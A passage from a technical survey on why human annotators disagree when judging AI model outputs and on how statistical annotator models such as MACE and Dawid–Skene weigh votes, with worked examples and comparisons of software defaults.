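Lack of skill is harder to detect, because unskilled annotators can agree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier analysed SummEval, a set of 1,700 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Across the criteria, alpha was 0.48 to 0.51 among the crowd workers, but at most 0.25 between crowd workers and experts. The crowd workers also gave similarly distributed scores on all four criteria, so they may have been rating a single general impression.

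Even attentive people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their own comparisons and chose the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called the response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Two annotators with identical tastes who were each this inconsistent would agree on 68% of comparisons, which is an alpha of only 0.36 if the two answers are equally common. This estimate is rough because it comes from 75 comparisons and counts a switch to "about the same" as a change of mind, but it suggests that individual inconsistency alone could keep alpha below 0.5.

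### Outputs too alike to separate

Gienapp and colleagues looked for pairs of responses that were too similar to compare consistently. They singled out the 290 of their 1,352 pairs for which, on at least four of the seven criteria, no answer received three of the five votes. Among the crowd workers, alpha on these pairs was −0.07.

That negative value is largely a result of the researchers choosing pairs on which annotators disagreed. With three possible answers, five votes lack a majority only if they split two, two and one. Only two of the ten pairings of votes then match, which is fewer than random answers would usually produce. Removing the 290 pairs raised alpha from 0.19 to 0.27, as expected given how they were chosen.

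Three of the researchers judged 30 of the 290 pairs themselves and reached an average alpha of 0.03. They knew the task well and had no reason to rush, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This is better evidence, though from a small sample, that many of the responses were about equally good. Closeness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however, since alpha was only 0.27 even on the pairs where the crowd produced majorities.

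The short-story study also suggests that agreement is lower when all the outputs come from strong models. An earlier study used the same five literary qualities to rate human stories and the output of 2023 models, many of them weak. The reliability of five readers' average scores was 0.60 in that study and about 0.27 for the newer stories, which all came from strong models. This measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if another group of readers would produce identical averages. The two studies also used different readers, and one collected ratings while the other collected comparisons, so model quality may not explain the entire drop.

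Researchers often deliberately choose pairs of outputs that are close in quality. Lv and colleagues generated several reports for each question, discarded the weaker ones and had experts compare the best two, because easy comparisons are of little use for training a reward model. Pairing a good report with a bad one would have raised kappa with the same experts and instructions. Kappa and alpha therefore depend on which pairs are chosen as well as on who judges them, and both are likely to fall as models improve and their outputs get closer in quality.

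Ties account for some of the disagreement too. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas generated by AI systems. Two annotators gave the same answer in 44% of cases, but they preferred opposite ideas in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one chose a tie and the other didn't. Lv and colleagues ruled out this kind of disagreement by barring ties.

### Vague criteria

Agreement varies a good deal between questions, even when the same people answer them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were. They agreed far more about similarity of form than about similarity of meaning. Other studies have comparable gaps:

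| What people judged | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two responses | form, 0.61 | meaning, 0.33 |
| SummEval summaries (experts only) | factual consistency, 0.80 | relevance, 0.40 |
| CrowdRAG-25 responses | coverage, 0.28 | consistency of style, 0.11 |
| Research reports, by topic | law, 0.50 | arts, 0.35 |
| Short stories | empathy, 0.19 | narrative complexity, 0.02 |

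People usually agree more when they can point to something in the text, such as a topic that one response covers and the other omits. The short stories don't fit this pattern, since empathy is no easier to point to than complexity. Low agreement also doesn't prove that a question is vague, because even a precise question about style will produce scattered votes if both responses in a CrowdRAG-25 pair have a perfectly consistent style.

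A stronger test is to change the instructions and keep the texts the same. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did this with a political science task, classifying texts by whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their first instructions, based on a published article, gave an alpha of 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, classified the same texts again and got 0.64.

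The three annotators were the researchers themselves, so some of the improvement may come from having written the rules together. But agreement between the humans and most of the newer language models also rose, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64, and the models were given only the written instructions. The task was classification rather than comparison, but a question like "which response is better overall?" leaves at least as much room for interpretation, and short definitions of each criterion take little time to write.

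Clearer rules can also hide a disagreement instead of resolving it. Lv and colleagues told their experts to prefer the more relevant report when the other was more complete. A rule like this makes labels more consistent, but the labels then partly reflect the researchers' priorities.

### Different tastes

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by reading the disputed pairs and working out why people might have disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different outputs and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They identified ten causes, and one pair could have several. The most important were:

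| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers the language model's mistakes, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that more than 75% involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

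The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the outputs. Two outputs nearly always differ in length or format, so it is easy to find a plausible difference in taste even if one annotator was guessing. The researchers also left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, where the most likely explanation is that the outputs were close in quality.

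More persuasively, they found that annotators strongly preferred opposite outputs in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. These annotators probably don't see the two outputs as interchangeable.

In the short-story study, one reader chose the story by the "reasoning" model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering) in 80% of pairs, and another did so in 37%. A reader choosing by coin flip 60 times would nearly always land between 37% and 63%, so the first reader did prefer that model's stories. Written comments also show that some readers cared more about clarity and others about emotional immediacy.

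The researchers offer two further, weaker arguments that the disagreement was genuine. They cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but coin flips would produce unanimity in about one pair in 60. They also note that readers' overall preferences matched their answers on particular qualities. This rules out random clicking on each question, but a reader who picked a story on a whim and then favoured it throughout would look just as consistent.

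Repeated judgements separate taste from noise better, because an annotator's taste should persist over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators re-rated some pairs of responses after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Every new rating was within one point of the first on the five-point scale. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that annotators had fairly stable views on similarity of meaning and that those views differed from person to person.

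### Three situations with the same alpha

Suppose annotators choose between two equally common answers, with no ties, and alpha is about 0.5. Two annotators then agree about 75% of the time. At least three very different situations could produce these figures.

If every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 85% of the time, raw agreement is 74.5% and alpha is 0.49.

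Alpha can be 0.5 when half of the comparisons are so clear that everyone agrees, and people choose at random in the other half because the outputs are equally good. Raw agreement is then 100% on the clear half and 50% on the rest, which averages 75%.

Agreement can also be this low when nobody makes mistakes, for example if 85% of people always want the shorter response and the other 15% always want the longer one. Two people drawn at random agree if both belong to the larger group (0.85² = 0.7225) or both to the smaller one (0.15² = 0.0225), so raw agreement is again 74.5% and alpha 0.49.

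The situations have quite different consequences for a majority vote:

| | Independent mistakes | Half coin flips | A minority with opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes split 5–0 | 44% | 53% | 44% |
| Five votes split 4–1 | 39% | 16% | 39% |
| Five votes split 3–2 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Same person gives the same answer again | about 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Majority of five | right 97% of the time | right on the clear half, arbitrary on the rest | follows the larger group 97% of the time |

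The 97% for independent mistakes is the chance that at least three of five annotators are right. If each is right with probability p, that chance is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

With p = 0.85, the three terms are 0.444, 0.392 and 0.138. The same method works for other values of alpha and other numbers of annotators, as long as everyone is equally skilled and makes mistakes independently:

| Alpha | One vote is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
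|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 63% | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| 0.19 | 72% | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.43 | 83% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.49 | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

If annotators disagree only because they make independent mistakes, a majority vote of five would be right 86% of the time at an agreement of 0.19, CrowdRAG-25's average, which would be good enough for many purposes. If they choose at random because the outputs are equally good, extra votes produce a meaningless label. If a minority has different tastes, extra votes make it more likely that the final label leaves out the minority's answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes majority votes at near-chance agreement as a "fragile artifact" of which annotators happened to take part.

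The distinction also affects how good a reward model can be. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' raw agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and they regard their own model's accuracy of 65.7%, measured against the majority vote of three experts, as close to it. If the experts' disagreements were coin flips on evenly matched reports, even a perfect model would match the majority only 71.4% of the time, so the bound would be correct. If the disagreements came from independent mistakes, a perfect model would match the majority 92% of the time, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

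Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but this figure can't show whether the disagreement came from coin flips or independent mistakes. With three votes and two answers, raw agreement of 71.4% implies about 57% unanimous pairs whatever the cause. Five votes are more informative, because coin flips produce more 3–2 splits and fewer 4–1 splits than independent mistakes do.

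Mistakes and a minority with opposite tastes produce the same splits, so even five votes can't distinguish them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, and only systematic variation is a pattern that a model can learn. Finding that pattern requires knowing who cast each vote. When tastes differ, the same people dissent repeatedly and give the same answers when asked again, whereas if people make independent mistakes, everyone dissents occasionally.

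## How does MACE decide whom to trust?

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model that infers labels and rates annotators at the same time, using only their votes. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* for crowdsourced language data, where some workers click through quickly to maximize their pay. Researchers usually know neither the right labels nor which annotators to trust, though knowing either would help them work out the other.

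A majority vote trusts everyone equally, so it fails if several people on the same comparison always click the first option. Another common approach is to remove the annotators who agree least with the rest. Hovy and colleagues object that this raises agreement whether or not the removed annotators were bad, and that it has no natural stopping point until only one annotator is left. MACE keeps every annotator but gives their votes different weights.

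### Knowing and guessing

The model is a simplified account of how votes come about. For each comparison:

1. There is one true label, and every possible answer is equally likely to be it.
2. Each annotator knows the true label with probability θ, their competence, and then reports it.
3. Otherwise the annotator guesses, using a personal set of probabilities called ξ (xi). Someone who guesses A 70% of the time, a tie 20% and B 10% has ξ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whatever the comparison.

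Competence differs from accuracy because a guess can be right. When there are two answers and a guess is equally likely to be either one, an annotator with competence θ is right with probability (1 + θ)/2. A competence of 0.5 therefore means 75% accuracy, and a competence of 0 means 50%.

Paun and colleagues give a real example of this difference in Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to things. Seven players who had confessed to spamming still had a median accuracy of 55%, because the category they kept choosing was often correct. For one of them, MACE estimated a competence of 0.00 and a 99% chance of guessing that category. It estimated a competence of 0.92 for an established player.

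Hovy and colleagues call guessing "spamming". Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out in *NUTMEG* that the term covers any departure from the true label, whatever the motive. An annotator who reads both outputs carefully but misunderstands the question also counts as guessing in the model.

Hovy and colleagues knew that competent annotators make mistakes even when they try. They left such mistakes out of MACE because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the votes as if they were real patterns.

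### From competence to a label

Suppose for now that every annotator's θ and ξ are known. The probability that the true label is t is then:

P(t | votes) ∝ product over annotators of [θ · 1(vote = t) + (1 − θ) · ξ(vote)]

The term 1(vote = t) is 1 if the annotator voted for t and 0 otherwise. The first part of the bracket covers an annotator who knew the answer, and the second covers one who guessed and happened to produce this vote. The probability of each label is its product divided by the sum of the products for all possible labels. The product includes only annotators who judged the comparison.

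With two answers and even guessing, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by (1 + θ)/(1 − θ). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so every vote has a weight of ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)). Here is a comparison on which two good annotators disagree with three poor ones:

| Annotator | Competence | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.8 | A | 2.20 |
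| 3 | 0.2 | B | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.1 | B | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.1 | B | 0.20 |

A gets 5.14 and B gets 0.81. The difference of 4.33 corresponds to odds of 76 to 1, so the probability of A is about 0.99, although the majority chose B.

If the competences are correct and annotators make their mistakes independently, no other way of combining the votes gives fewer errors on average. Bonald and Combes (2016) prove this in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, extending a result from the 1980s to annotators who skip some items. A vote gets more weight when there are more possible answers, because annotators who guess are less likely to pick the same one. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) give the weights for any number of answers K in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. In terms of competence θ, each weight is ln((1 + (K − 1)θ)/(1 − θ)). At a competence of 0.8, the weight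 is 2.20 with two answers and 2.56 with three.

Now suppose that annotator 3 answers A 95% of the time when guessing. This person's vote for B is then unlikely to be a guess. It multiplies the odds of B by (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05) = 6, which is a weight of 1.79 instead of 0.41, and the probability of A falls from 0.99 to 0.95. A vote for A would have had a weight of only 0.23.

Someone with a competence of 0 has no influence, because their votes are equally likely whatever the true label is. Three people who click A on everything can decide every majority vote among five annotators, but they add nothing to the weighted total once the model estimates their competence at 0.

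### Estimating competence without an answer key

MACE estimates θ and ξ with expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from rough values and improves them in rounds of two steps each.

In the first step, the program treats the current θ and ξ as correct and calculates the probability of each label, as above. It also calculates how likely it is that each vote came from knowledge rather than a guess:

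P(knew) = P(vote is the true label) × θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · ξ(vote))

In the second step, an annotator's new θ is the average of P(knew) over the comparisons they judged. For the new ξ, each vote counts as 1 − P(knew) of a guess, and ξ(A) is the share of these guesses that went to A.

In the example with five annotators, P(knew) is 0.94 for annotator 1 and 0.004 for annotator 3, so this comparison raises the first annotator's competence slightly and lowers the third's. The ξ in the formula also accounts for annotators' habits, so an annotator who nearly always answers A earns little credit for voting A when A turns out to be right.

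A very small dataset shows how the rounds work. Three annotators judge four comparisons, and their votes are AAA, BBB, AAB and BBA. Annotators 1 and 2 always agree, while annotator 3 dissents half the time. Everyone starts with a competence of 0.5 and guesses evenly:

| Round | Competence of 1 and 2 | Competence of 3 | Probability of the majority's answer on the split comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
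| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

The first round is close to an ordinary majority vote. Annotator 3 then loses some influence for having dissented. This makes the majority's answers more certain, which lowers annotator 3's estimated competence further. Without smoothing or priors, the competence estimates approach 1 for the majority and 0 for annotator 3.

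Four comparisons are far too few to justify this result, because two people guessing at random with even odds would agree on all four one time in 16. The same feedback works on large datasets, where agreement on hundreds of comparisons can't plausibly be a coincidence.

EM improves the fit in every round, but it can settle on a solution that is only locally best. So Hovy and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points, for 50 rounds each, and kept the solution that made the observed votes most probable. They also added a small constant to every count (0.1 divided by the number of possible labels) so that a few votes couldn't push an estimate to 0 or 1.

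### Agreement between pairs

The information about competence comes from how often annotators agree with each other. If everyone is equally competent, alpha is θ². The same reasoning works for two annotators with different competences θ₁ and θ₂, again with equally common answers and even guessing. If there are K possible answers, the two always agree when both know the true label, which has probability θ₁θ₂, and otherwise agree with probability 1/K. Raw agreement is therefore:

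θ₁θ₂ + (1 − θ₁θ₂)/K

With K labels, two annotators would agree by chance 1/K of the time. Correcting their expected agreement for chance as kappa does, by subtracting 1/K and dividing by 1 − 1/K, gives θ₁θ₂, the product of their competences.

One pair isn't enough to separate the two factors. A chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 could come from competences of 0.9 and 0.8, or from 1 and 0.72. A third annotator solves this. For annotators 1, 2 and 3 in the first example, the agreements would be 0.72 for the first and second, 0.18 for the first and third, and 0.16 for the second and third. Bonald and Combes show that the first annotator's competence is then:

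θ₁ = √(0.72 × 0.18 / 0.16) = 0.9

The other two follow by division. This requires at least three annotators who aren't purely guessing. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) also uses statistics for pairs of annotators to estimate the simpler model in which each annotator has a single accuracy. MACE uses the entire pattern of votes, which helps it detect uneven guessing, but most of its evidence about competence comes from these pairwise statistics.

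A pool of annotators with low average agreement can still contain a few very good ones. The five annotators in the first example have an average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.145 across their ten pairs, the same as a pool in which everyone had a competence of 0.38. But the two good annotators in the example can settle almost any comparison by themselves if the model has enough data to identify them.

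Estimating annotators' competence takes more data when agreement is low. According to Bonald and Combes, the number of items needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the best annotators' competence, so halving that competence multiplies the number by about 16. The number also quadruples if each annotator judges half as large a share of the items, because two annotators then have only a quarter as many in common.

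CrowdRAG-25 is a difficult case on both counts. Its average alpha was 0.19, and a typical worker judged 16 pairs of responses, each with four other people, so they shared a pair with at most 64 of the other 419 workers. MACE can still link workers who have no pairs in common through other workers, but each link adds uncertainty.

### Prior assumptions about annotators

Hovy and colleagues noticed that plain EM spread its estimates of annotators' competence too evenly. Most annotators in their data were good. They therefore added a second version that uses variational Bayes, which combines the votes with assumptions made in advance (priors).

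The prior for competence is a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, which favors values near 0 and 1. It puts 41% of its probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if all values were equally likely. This assumes that people either try to answer correctly or don't care, and that hardly anyone tries only a little. Using priors affects only the second step of each round, where the program adds them to the counts and transforms the totals before dividing.

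They tested both versions on three older crowdsourced datasets with ten votes per item and answer keys from experts. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the share of items that annotators actually got right:

| Measure | Does it follow? | Order of events | Word senses |
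|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa with others | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Competence, plain EM | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Competence, variational version | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The variational version was best on all three tasks. Kappa did badly on word senses because nearly everyone was right and a few answers dominated. All three tasks have answers that experts can look up or reason out, so they favor a model that assumes a true label. The priors can also do harm, since the variational version did worse than plain EM in simulations where most annotators were spammers.

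The prior for guessing habits is a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter set to 10. It works roughly like adding ten imaginary guesses for each possible answer, which pulls ξ towards even guessing. The effect is large when annotators judge few comparisons. If someone answers A on all of 16 comparisons with three options, and the model attributes every vote to guessing, the estimate of ξ(A) is only about 0.56. With a prior of 0.5, it is about 0.94. The prior of 10 therefore gives a person who always clicks A more credit when A happens to be right.

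An experiment by Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, may illustrate this. They took two datasets and added artificial annotators who always gave the most common answer. MACE identified all of them in DICES-350, where each person rates 350 items on a three-point scale, but did badly in a 16-question survey of crowd workers that used a seven-point scale.

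Fleisig and colleagues attribute the failure to the survey's answers, which cluster around the same value, so a fixed answer often matches other people's. If they used the original prior, it probably contributed too. With seven options, that prior would add 70 imaginary guesses to the 16 real answers, keeping the estimated probability of the fixed answer at or below about 0.30. The corresponding limit in DICES-350 is 0.95.

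### Uncertain comparisons and known answers

MACE calculates a probability for every label, so researchers can leave the least certain comparisons unlabelled. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the possible labels. Entropy is 0 when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely, reaching 0.69 for two labels and 1.10 for three. The comparison with the five annotators has an entropy of 0.07.

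Typical entropy varies by dataset, so users choose what share of comparisons to keep instead of setting an entropy cutoff. At a threshold of 0.9, the program leaves about the most uncertain tenth of comparisons blank. In one of Hovy and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy from 93% to 95%. When the comparisons are between model outputs, the blanks would include many pairs of similar quality, so a reward model's training data would contain fewer close calls.

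Researchers can also supply the correct answers for some items. MACE then fixes those labels during the first step of each round and uses them to estimate each annotator's competence. Platforms often use such control items only to exclude people who fail them, whereas MACE uses them to adjust the weight of each person's other votes. Hovy and colleagues found that known answers helped MACE more than they helped a majority vote, especially when few answers were supplied.

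Good control items are hard to find for subjective criteria. Pairs in which one response is off topic or unreadable are the obvious candidates, but nearly everyone gets these right. MACE estimates only one competence per annotator, so many easy controls would make annotators look better at close comparisons than they are.

### What the model assumes

MACE assumes that each item has one true label, so if two groups of annotators want different things, members of the smaller group can end up with a low competence estimate however carefully they vote. Ivey and colleagues simulated annotators from a majority and a minority whose true opinions differed on some items. MACE's estimates had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the annotators' real competence.

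The current instructions for *MACE*, the researchers' own program, acknowledge the assumption that each question has one true label. For questions with several valid answers, they suggest using a prior that treats most annotators as reliable and showing the probabilities of all labels instead of only the most probable one. But these are still probabilities that each answer is the one true label, not estimates of how many people prefer it. Assuming that annotators are reliable can also make the probabilities more extreme. If five people each have a competence of 0.5, a 3–2 split gives the winning answer a probability of 0.75. If each has a competence of 0.9, the same split gives it 0.95.

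MACE infers competence from agreement, so when annotators' errors are not independent, it can overrate people who make the same mistake. Suppose five annotators judge thousands of comparisons without ties. Three of them judge quality, and each is independently right 85% of the time. The other two always choose the longer output, which is better exactly half the time.

The solution that fits these votes best gives the two who follow length a competence of 1 and the other three a competence of 0. This is because two people never disagreeing is less likely to happen by chance than three people agreeing, pair by pair, on 74.5% of comparisons. (The average log-likelihood per comparison is −2.77, against −3.16 for the solution that relies on the three.) The inferred labels would then be right only 50% of the time, compared with about 80% for a majority vote. More restarts wouldn't help, because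 they only make the program more likely to find this solution.

Real preferences for length are rarely so rigid, but checking whether the annotators with the highest competence mostly choose the longer output is easy.

**MACE assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult.** An annotator's θ is the same for an obvious comparison and a very close one. Suppose again that half of the comparisons are clear to everyone and the other half are coin flips. With five votes per comparison, plain EM would estimate everyone's competence at about 0.66 and give the winning side of a 3–2 split an 83% probability of being correct, even though the result is a coin flip.

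Other models, such as those that Paun and colleagues compare with MACE, include a difficulty parameter for each item. Hovy and colleagues left this out of MACE because item difficulty adds far more parameters than annotator competence does, and they got similar accuracy without it.

**Unordered answers.** MACE treats a tie as another category, so a vote for A is no closer to a tie than to B. Suppose five equally competent annotators, who pick each answer equally often when they guess, vote A, A, tie, tie and B. MACE gives A and a tie the same probability. A model that placed a tie between A and B would count the vote for B as favoring a tie over A. MACE can still learn that someone overuses the tie button, and it then gives their ties less weight and their other votes more.

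MACE starts by assuming that each answer is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable if researchers label the two outputs A and B at random and there are no ties. It is less reasonable if they code votes by model and one model usually wins, or if ties occur but are rare. In those cases, researchers can give the program a file with the expected frequency of each label.

The coding also determines which habits ξ can represent. If researchers code votes by model, ξ can represent a habit of voting for model X, and if they code by screen side, a habit of clicking left. If each text keeps a random label and annotators see the texts in different orders, someone who always clicks left looks like someone who guesses each label equally often. MACE should still estimate their competence as near 0.

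### Default settings in current software

Three programs make MACE easy to run, but their defaults differ from the settings in the original experiments. One is the researchers' own program, whose options the MACE repository describes. The others are Crowd-Kit, a Python library for combining crowdsourced labels, and Potato, a tool for collecting annotations. The settings below come from Crowd-Kit's *Classification* and Potato's *MACE Annotator Competence Estimation*:

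| Setting | Hovy and colleagues | MACE program | Crowd-Kit | Potato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds per start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Method | both | variational | variational | variational |
| Prior for competence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior for guessing | 10 | no option | no option | 0.5 |

Ten restarts are more likely than 100 to miss the best solution, particularly if two quite different solutions fit the votes almost equally well. Running the program several times with different random seeds is an easy check. If the labels change between runs, the number of restarts is too low.

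With Potato's weaker prior for guessing, MACE needs relatively few votes to detect someone who always clicks A. But a good annotator guesses only occasionally, and if those few guesses all happen to be A, MACE can overestimate how strongly the annotator's guesses favor A and give their votes for B too much weight. With 16 comparisons per person, it is worth running MACE with both priors and looking at the comparisons whose labels change.

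Potato runs MACE only on items with at least three annotators, and only when there are at least five such items. Three annotators are the theoretical minimum for distinguishing their individual competences, but five items are far too few to estimate them.

Both Potato and the current instructions for *MACE* suggest that an annotator with a competence below 0.5 may be a spammer. This advice also needs care, because a competence of 0.5 means 75% accuracy when there are two answers. In CrowdRAG-25, the alpha of 0.19 would imply a competence of about 0.44 if all workers were equally competent, so this threshold would flag the typical worker as a possible spammer.

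The *MACE* instructions likewise describe an entropy above 1.5 as high uncertainty. The program uses natural logarithms, so entropy cannot reach 1.5 with two or three possible answers, even if the votes contain no information.

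## How do other annotator models differ from MACE?

MACE describes each annotator with one competence and one set of guessing habits, and treats every comparison as equally difficult. Other models describe annotators or comparisons in more detail, but need enough votes to estimate each extra parameter. Ranking models estimate a score for each output or system instead of a label for each comparison.

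### A confusion matrix for each annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the oldest of these models for medical records, where several doctors may note different answers from the same patient. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. Here is an invented matrix for someone who avoids ties:

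| True label | Votes A | Votes tie | Votes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Tie | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 85% |

This person is reliable when one output is better but nearly always picks a side when the two are equal.

Let e(t, v) be the chance that an annotator votes v when the true label is t, and π(t) the share of comparisons with true label t. The probability of the votes on one comparison is then:

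P(votes) = π(A) ∏ e(A, v) + π(tie) ∏ e(tie, v) + π(B) ∏ e(B, v)

Each product runs over the annotators who judged the comparison, using each person's own matrix. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums over all comparisons. As in MACE, expectation-maximization (EM) estimates the unknown values in rounds of two steps:

1. The probability of each label for a comparison is that label's term in the sum, divided by the whole sum.
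2. An annotator's new e(t, v) is the total probability of t over the comparisons where they voted v, divided by the total probability of t over all the comparisons they judged. The new π(t) is the average probability of t over all comparisons.

For example, if the tie probabilities on an annotator's comparisons add up to 20, and 2 of that total comes from comparisons where they voted for a tie, their e(tie, tie) becomes 0.10.

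Suppose two people with the matrix above judge the same comparison, and one votes A and the other B. If the three labels are equally common, a tie has a probability of 0.54, although neither person voted for it. If only 10% of comparisons are true ties, A and B are each almost twice as likely as a tie. MACE can't produce the first result with its default settings, because it would have to treat both votes as guesses.

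MACE also underrates this annotator. Under MACE, someone with competence θ reports a true tie as a tie with probability at least θ, so a 10% rate on true ties would by itself limit their competence to 0.10. Their good record on the other comparisons raises the estimate, but if a third of comparisons were true ties, the best-fitting competence would still be only about 0.3.

Unlike MACE, a confusion matrix can also capture the order of the answers, where a tie falls between A and B. This annotator's vote for A multiplies the odds of A over B by 8.5, but the odds of A over a tie by only 1.9.

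With K possible answers, a confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, because each of its K rows must add up to 1. A MACE annotator has K free parameters, one for competence and K − 1 for the guessing probabilities.

| Possible answers | MACE | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (A or B) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (A, tie or B) | 3 | 6 |
| 5 (as in MultiPref) | 5 | 20 |

When there are only two possible answers, the models are nearly equivalent. Any confusion matrix that is no worse than chance corresponds to a MACE annotator whose competence is the chance of voting A when A is true minus the chance of voting A when B is true. The models still differ in their priors, their label frequencies and how they treat annotators who do worse than chance.

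Dawid–Skene's extra parameters are harder to estimate when ties are allowed, because there are fewer votes per parameter. For each criterion that allows ties, CrowdRAG-25 has 6,760 votes from 420 workers, which is 2.7 votes per Dawid–Skene parameter and 5.4 per MACE parameter. If a fifth of an average worker's 16 pairs are true ties, the middle row of that worker's Dawid–Skene matrix depends on about three votes.

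Paun and colleagues tested for this problem by hiding a fifth of each annotator's votes at a time and having six models predict them. On a word-sense task with three answers, where the median annotator had labelled 20 items, Dawid–Skene made the worst predictions. Its average log probability per item was −1.19, against −0.70 for MACE (closer to zero is better). On the Phrase Detectives game, where a handful of players supplied most of the votes, Dawid–Skene did better than MACE, with −2.99 against −3.52.

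There is a cheaper way to represent tie avoidance. If researchers label the two outputs A and B at random, annotators have no reason to make different errors on each. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, recommend assuming equal error rates when categories have no natural order, as when people choose between two brands. Extending this to ties leaves three free values per annotator:

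- how often they choose the better output
- how often they call a tie when one output is better
- how often they recognize a true tie

That is as many as in MACE, and the example matrix has exactly this form.

Dawid–Skene also estimates how common each label is, instead of assuming equal frequencies. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two mediocre annotators vote for a category that covers 20% of items, and a better annotator votes for the other category. The probability that the better annotator is right is 0.89, but it would be 0.66 if the categories were equally common. If researchers code each vote by the model it favours, close comparisons therefore tend to go to the model that usually wins.

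A confusion matrix can also describe an annotator who is usually wrong, perhaps because they misread the question and chose the worse output. The model then treats their vote for one output as evidence for the other. Passonneau and Carpenter found no such annotators in their data.

Because of this flexibility, a solution with every label reversed and every annotator unreliable fits the votes as well as the right solution. Paun and colleagues used about five items with known labels per category to identify the right one. Han and colleagues instead ruled out annotators who do worse than chance.

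### Annotators with few votes

Hierarchical models assume annotators vary around a common average, and estimate both the average and the spread from the data. An annotator's estimate stays close to the average if they have cast few votes, and mostly reflects their own record once they have cast many.

Suppose the average accuracy in a pool is 75% and counts as much as 20 comparisons. An annotator who got all four of their comparisons right would have an estimated accuracy of 79% (19 out of 24), and one who got 95 out of 100 right would have 92% (110 out of 120). In a real hierarchical model, the weight given to the average depends on how much annotators differ in accuracy. If they are all alike, everyone gets nearly the same estimate.

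In the word-sense test, a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene raised the score from −1.19 to −0.63, slightly better than MACE's. This makes it a good candidate for data like CrowdRAG-25, where each worker judged about as many items as the median annotator in that test.

A single average poorly describes a pool that mixes skilled and weak annotators. Phrase Detectives had a few skilled players and many weaker ones, and on its data the hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene inferred labels less accurately than either the ordinary version or MACE. Paun and colleagues suggest allowing for several clusters of annotators. MultiPref has a similar mixture, of ordinary crowd workers and screened experts, so estimating a separate average for each group would make sense.

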